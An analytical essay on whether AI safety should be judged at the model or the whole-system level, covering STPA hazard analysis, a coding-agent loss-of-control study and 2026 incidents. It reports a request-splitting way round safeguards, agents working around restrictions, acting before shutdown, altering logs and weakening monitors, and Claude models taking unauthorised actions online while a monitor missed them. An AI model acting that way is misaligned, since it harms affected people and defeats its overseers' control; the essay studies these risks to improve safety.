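Dobbe's brief of February 2025 responded to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had published a week earlier. That report defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and a system as one or more models together with other components, such as user interfaces and content filters. Dobbe objected that these definitions leave out the users and the organisations around them, and that nobody can tell whether an output is harmful without knowing where it goes.

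In the report's second edition, Bengio and colleagues describe ways to get round a model's safeguards, such as splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. In their invented example, a user asks in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch, and in another which of its wires must touch to start the car. Each answer might pass a test of the model's outputs, but together they explain how to steal a car.

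Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron because safety depends on context. People can use a general-purpose model in many contexts, so its developer cannot specify in advance everything that safety would require. But this shows only that nobody can certify such a model as safe for every use. A hospital could still restrict the model to one task, have staff check its answers, and analyse the hazards of that arrangement. Dobbe's practical advice is also milder than the slogan: simpler models or other solutions that engineers can analyse may make more sense in many safety-critical settings.

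The first report was also less narrow than its definitions suggest. As Dobbe acknowledges, it named system safety as a useful approach, though not in its executive summary. Developers can't foresee every use of a model, which is a reason to build safeguards into it. A developer doesn't know which hospital, school or criminal will use the model, but can train it to refuse to help anyone make a bomb. Bengio and colleagues call a safer model "a first line of defence". Such safeguards matter most for open-weight models, which developers can't recall once people have downloaded them. Users can remove some of the safeguards, but filtering dangerous material from the training data shows promise in making models harder to misuse.

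Kroll and colleagues accommodate this reply by treating good results on tests of bias, robustness or alignment as necessary for responsible design but insufficient to establish safety. Their title alludes to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, and to the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of a model's performance. Their position is more persuasive than calling safe general-purpose AI a contradiction, because it gives technical work a definite role.

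They are less convincing when they reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, arguing that risk arises when components interact in particular real-world systems. A hazard analysis should consider what each component might do under the worst conditions. A very capable model is also a component, and system safety offers no reason to exclude its behaviour in advance.

The 2026 edition removed the mention of outputs from the definition that Dobbe had criticised. It defines safety as "being unlikely to cause harm", whether through misuse or malfunction. It also has a glossary entry for STPA, lists system safety analysis among the methods for assessing risk, and says that effective technical safeguards do not ensure safety on their own. Dobbe was one of its many informal reviewers, and Shalaleh Rismani, who has written with Dobbe on hazard analysis for AI, was one of its core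 writers.

The new definition resolves the objection about outputs, but the word "unlikely" makes safety a matter of probability, and Leveson warns against relying on probability in her third lesson. The definition of a system has hardly changed. It still covers models and components such as a chat interface, but not the nurse who acts on a chatbot's advice or the hospital that told the nurse to use it.

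## Where the two sides disagree, and what the evidence shows

Counting the nurse and the hospital as part of an AI system makes a safety analysis longer and harder to check. The extra work is worthwhile only if it reveals dangers that tests of the model would miss. System-safety researchers say it does, because many dangers arise from interactions between a model and the people around it. Developers can reply that a model test produces a number others can reproduce, whereas a hazard analysis lists what might go wrong, and writing a long list takes no special skill.

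### Do hazard analyses find what model tests miss?

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined an imaginary AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They based the company on laws and on documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

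One of their three methods was STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, which has four steps:

| Step | What the analysts do | Example from the coding-agent study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Define the purpose | List the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that rule those hazards out | Loss: people lose control of the company's code. Hazard: the safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities |
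| 2. Model the control structure | Draw who controls what, and what feedback each controller gets | The safety team and the engineers can each shut down the agent, which writes the code |
| 3. Identify unsafe control actions | Ask how each action could cause a hazard if a controller omits it, takes it, mistimes it, or stops it too soon or too late | The safety team shuts the agent down after it has already done harm |
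| 4. Identify loss scenarios | Work out why that might happen | The team sees the danger, but its approval procedure takes too long |

Analysts derive a constraint by stating the opposite of a hazard. Here, the constraint is that the safeguards must always match or exceed the model's abilities. If the model's abilities exceed the safeguards anyway, the company must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. To detect it, the company has to know what the model can do, which it learns from model tests. The system-level constraint therefore depends on model testing, which its supporters consider insufficient.

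In the shutdown example, the wider analysis reveals a delay in the company's review process that a test of the model alone can't. Public documents describe a gap of about 30 minutes between the end of an agent's interaction and a human review. At a hypothetical rate of one action every ten seconds, an agent could take 180 more actions in that time.

A sister method, which checks a plan of operations for gaps, produced about 50 items. Four duties had no named holder in the public record:

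- keeping the rules on the agent's access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models
- pausing or restricting a model that the company no longer trusts
- reporting incidents to the regulator

California law already requires the risk assessments and the incident reports. Carlucci and colleagues also found that the published rules name someone who can expand a model's use before a full audit, but nobody who can reduce it. That finding seems doubtful, because according to their own table, the same officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment.

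The study has clear limits, most of which Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. A duty that nobody publicly holds may be assigned to someone inside the company. Other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. A language model helped to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which a second instance grouped into about 30 types, and nobody ranked the results by likelihood or severity. Nobody ran model tests on the same case, so the claim that such tests would have missed these findings is itself untested. It is convincing for the missing duties, because testing a model cannot show who has the authority to switch it off.

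Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, had earlier applied STPA to three real cases: a model being designed in the Netherlands to warn of sepsis in premature babies, a system being developed in Canada to set insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The sepsis case includes a hazard that arises outside the model. The tool is supposed to raise the alarm before doctors suspect an infection, but the team preparing the data might include variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion. A model trained on those variables could score very well in tests but flag only infections that doctors already suspected. A careful engineer might catch this problem without STPA, but the accuracy score would not reveal it.

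Rismani and colleagues turned their experience into a step-by-step guide and tested a draft with four graduate students. They showed that people can apply STPA to AI with few changes. They didn't compare STPA with any other method, so the study can't show that it finds more than others do. None of the three cases involved an AI agent.

For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (2024), Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues interviewed twelve professionals at ten Dutch government organisations. These data scientists, managers and supervisors mentioned poor data and algorithms, but also complex organisations and systems, weak safety cultures and a lack of knowledge. In one case, a citizen kept suffering from wrong decisions until the agencies involved met and discovered that one of them had misread data from another. Testing each agency's software separately would probably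 not have revealed this error.

None of the professionals mentioned any of four things considered essential in system safety: explicit safety goals, attention to wider causes in a system's design, a worked-out control structure, and the tendency of systems to drift towards higher risk. Delfos and colleagues conclude that these deserve more attention. They may be right, but the interviewers asked only broad questions about risks and how to reduce them. The researchers also began their analysis with categories from system safety. They counted answers that fitted the theory as support for it, and treated missing topics as gaps in practice rather than in the theory.

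*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* applies system safety to a model that a major Dutch city once used to detect welfare fraud. It identifies five types of hazard that could have occurred. Like the other studies, it does not show how many of these hazards occur in practice, which would take a different kind of study.

A fair trial would give two teams equal time, one to test a model and the other to analyse the same deployment with STPA. Each team would write down its predictions before launch, and a year later somebody else would count how many of the actual incidents each had foreseen. The count would have to allow for the length of each list, since a team could foresee more incidents just by making more predictions.

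### When an AI can act on its controllers

An AI agent might persuade an operator not to press the emergency button, which a chemical reactor cannot do. An agent could also alter the logs that its overseers read or weaken the code that monitors it. On a larger scale, AI systems could influence the politicians and courts at the top of the control structure. Leveson developed her method for systems in which the controlled process does not act against the people overseeing it, so it is reasonable to doubt that the method suits a process that can. On this view, the priority is to build a model that doesn't try to resist control.

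The systems view is worth keeping because it shows where an AI could undermine control. Every controller has to observe, understand, decide and act, and an AI could interfere with each of these steps. False logs, for example, make it harder for a company to observe its AI, and lobbying can distort a regulator's decisions. On this view, loss of control is a series of breaches, each making the next one easier, and people have several chances to interrupt it. But they have to plan for an AI that works against them as well as for accidents, which makes safety partly a security problem.

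The coding-agent study partly supports both positions. Its STPA scenarios include an agent that works around a restriction and one that takes a last action when it detects a shutdown is coming. But the study also uses a method for examining how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm, and this method assumes that everyone is doing their best. Carlucci and colleagues say an agent deliberately evading its monitors would violate this assumption.

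Some evidence now comes from real incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July Anthropic had described the three cases it then knew of as closer to operational failures. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also misbehaved by explaining away evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly.

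The incidents partly support each side. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the partner had isolated the tests from the internet as intended, which supports the systems side. But the choice of model also mattered. When Anthropic simulated a similar situation, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures should be interpreted cautiously, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and any model that believed it was in a simulation was correct.

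A separate incident is harder to blame on a configuration error. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A system-safety analyst could still object to giving the model access without the usual safeguards. But even a connection that works as intended is safe only if the model behaves well or something else stops the model when it doesn't.

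Decisions at Anthropic also contributed to the model's behaviour. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises meant to teach it appropriate limits. It released the version without the exercises because employees found it much more usable and early safety tests showed only a small difference between the two. Anthropic now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably made the model less safe. An investigator could reasonably attribute the behaviour to a flaw in the model or to a bad decision by the company.

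Anthropic tested whether one of its AI monitoring systems would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the situation as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Carlucci and colleagues had described a similar weakness in human code review, where reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its code tend to confirm the explanation instead of checking the code independently. This is one success from a long list of possible problems, and the reviewer was an AI model instead of a person, but it is still a good example of a systems analysis identifying a weakness that later appeared in practice.

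Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions or evade oversight. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how a control structure would cope with a model that was trying to defeat it. AI companies already run exercises in which they instruct an agent to sabotage code, then check whether the monitors notice. To test the larger claim, these exercises would have to include the people who receive the alert and decide whether to stop the agent. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation of the incidents.

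### Can public deliberation produce a usable specification?

Dobbe and colleagues want the people affected by a system to help decide what it should do. An engineer might object that a public meeting will produce a demand such as "be fair", which nobody can turn into code. But public bodies often lack a precise specification anyway. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) followed a public-sector machine-learning project for 15 months and found that nobody had written down its requirements. The Dutch professionals Delfos and colleagues interviewed had no norms for how accurate or easy to explain a model had to be.

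Sometimes engineers need surprisingly little from the public. Suppose police software finds a possible match, and $p$ is the probability that it is correct. Let $F$ be the harm of a wrongful match and $M$ the harm of missing a real suspect. Reporting the match has an expected harm of $(1-p)F$, and staying silent has an expected harm of $pM$. Reporting is the less harmful choice when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

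If residents consider a wrongful match four times as bad as a missed suspect, the threshold is 80%, the default setting that the ACLU used in its test of Rekognition. If they consider it 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%, which Amazon recommended for police work. This simplified calculation, made here for illustration, treats the software's confidence score as a true probability, which it may not be. It shows that a single ratio could be enough for the engineers, although getting residents to agree on one is difficult.

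In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked the public for rules for a chatbot. About 1,000 American adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of this constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The new model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and it showed less social bias.

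Engineers can therefore train a model on rules that come from the public. But the voters fell into two groups, and the researchers left out statements on which the groups disagreed, such as one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Disagreements like this call for deliberation, but the participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them.

In a newer exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their answers with its own written rules. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and postponed or rejected others. The consultation was useful, but OpenAI kept the final decision, and Dobbe and colleagues want dissent to have more force than that.

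Hazard analysis has the same problem, because somebody has to choose which losses to consider. Carlucci and colleagues took the position of the developer and its executives, so their six losses include revenue and reputation but not deaths outside the company. They chose this position to keep the analysis manageable, and they say it appears to understate the stakes. Residents near a data centre or patients in a hospital would probably list different losses.

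A better trial would use a decision that people disagree about and that ends in a number, such as the threshold for police matches. After the police promised to use the result, two separate panels of residents could hear the same evidence and discuss it. If the panels chose similar thresholds, deliberation would look like a workable way to write a specification. If one chose 80% and the other 99%, the result would depend heavily on who was on the panel. The city might still prefer a panel's decision to a company's default setting, but it would have to defend the choice because the procedure was fair, not because it revealed what residents want.

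### Signs of convergence

The two sides have moved closer together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced in July 2026, lists system safety assessment as a separate research area alongside tests of AI systems. Its steering committee includes both Bengio and Russell. The document also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. System-safety researchers have made similar arguments, although the document covers technical research and leaves policy to others.

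AI companies are also borrowing from older safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers public releases and some internal uses of its models, and addresses in particular the risk that a model evades oversight. Some developers use safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

In a 2011 article, Leveson warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe, as in a safety case, tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommends STPA, in which analysts look for ways the system could become unsafe. A company could combine the two methods by starting its safety case with a hazard analysis from a team that has no stake in the release, and then showing how it controls each hazard the team found.
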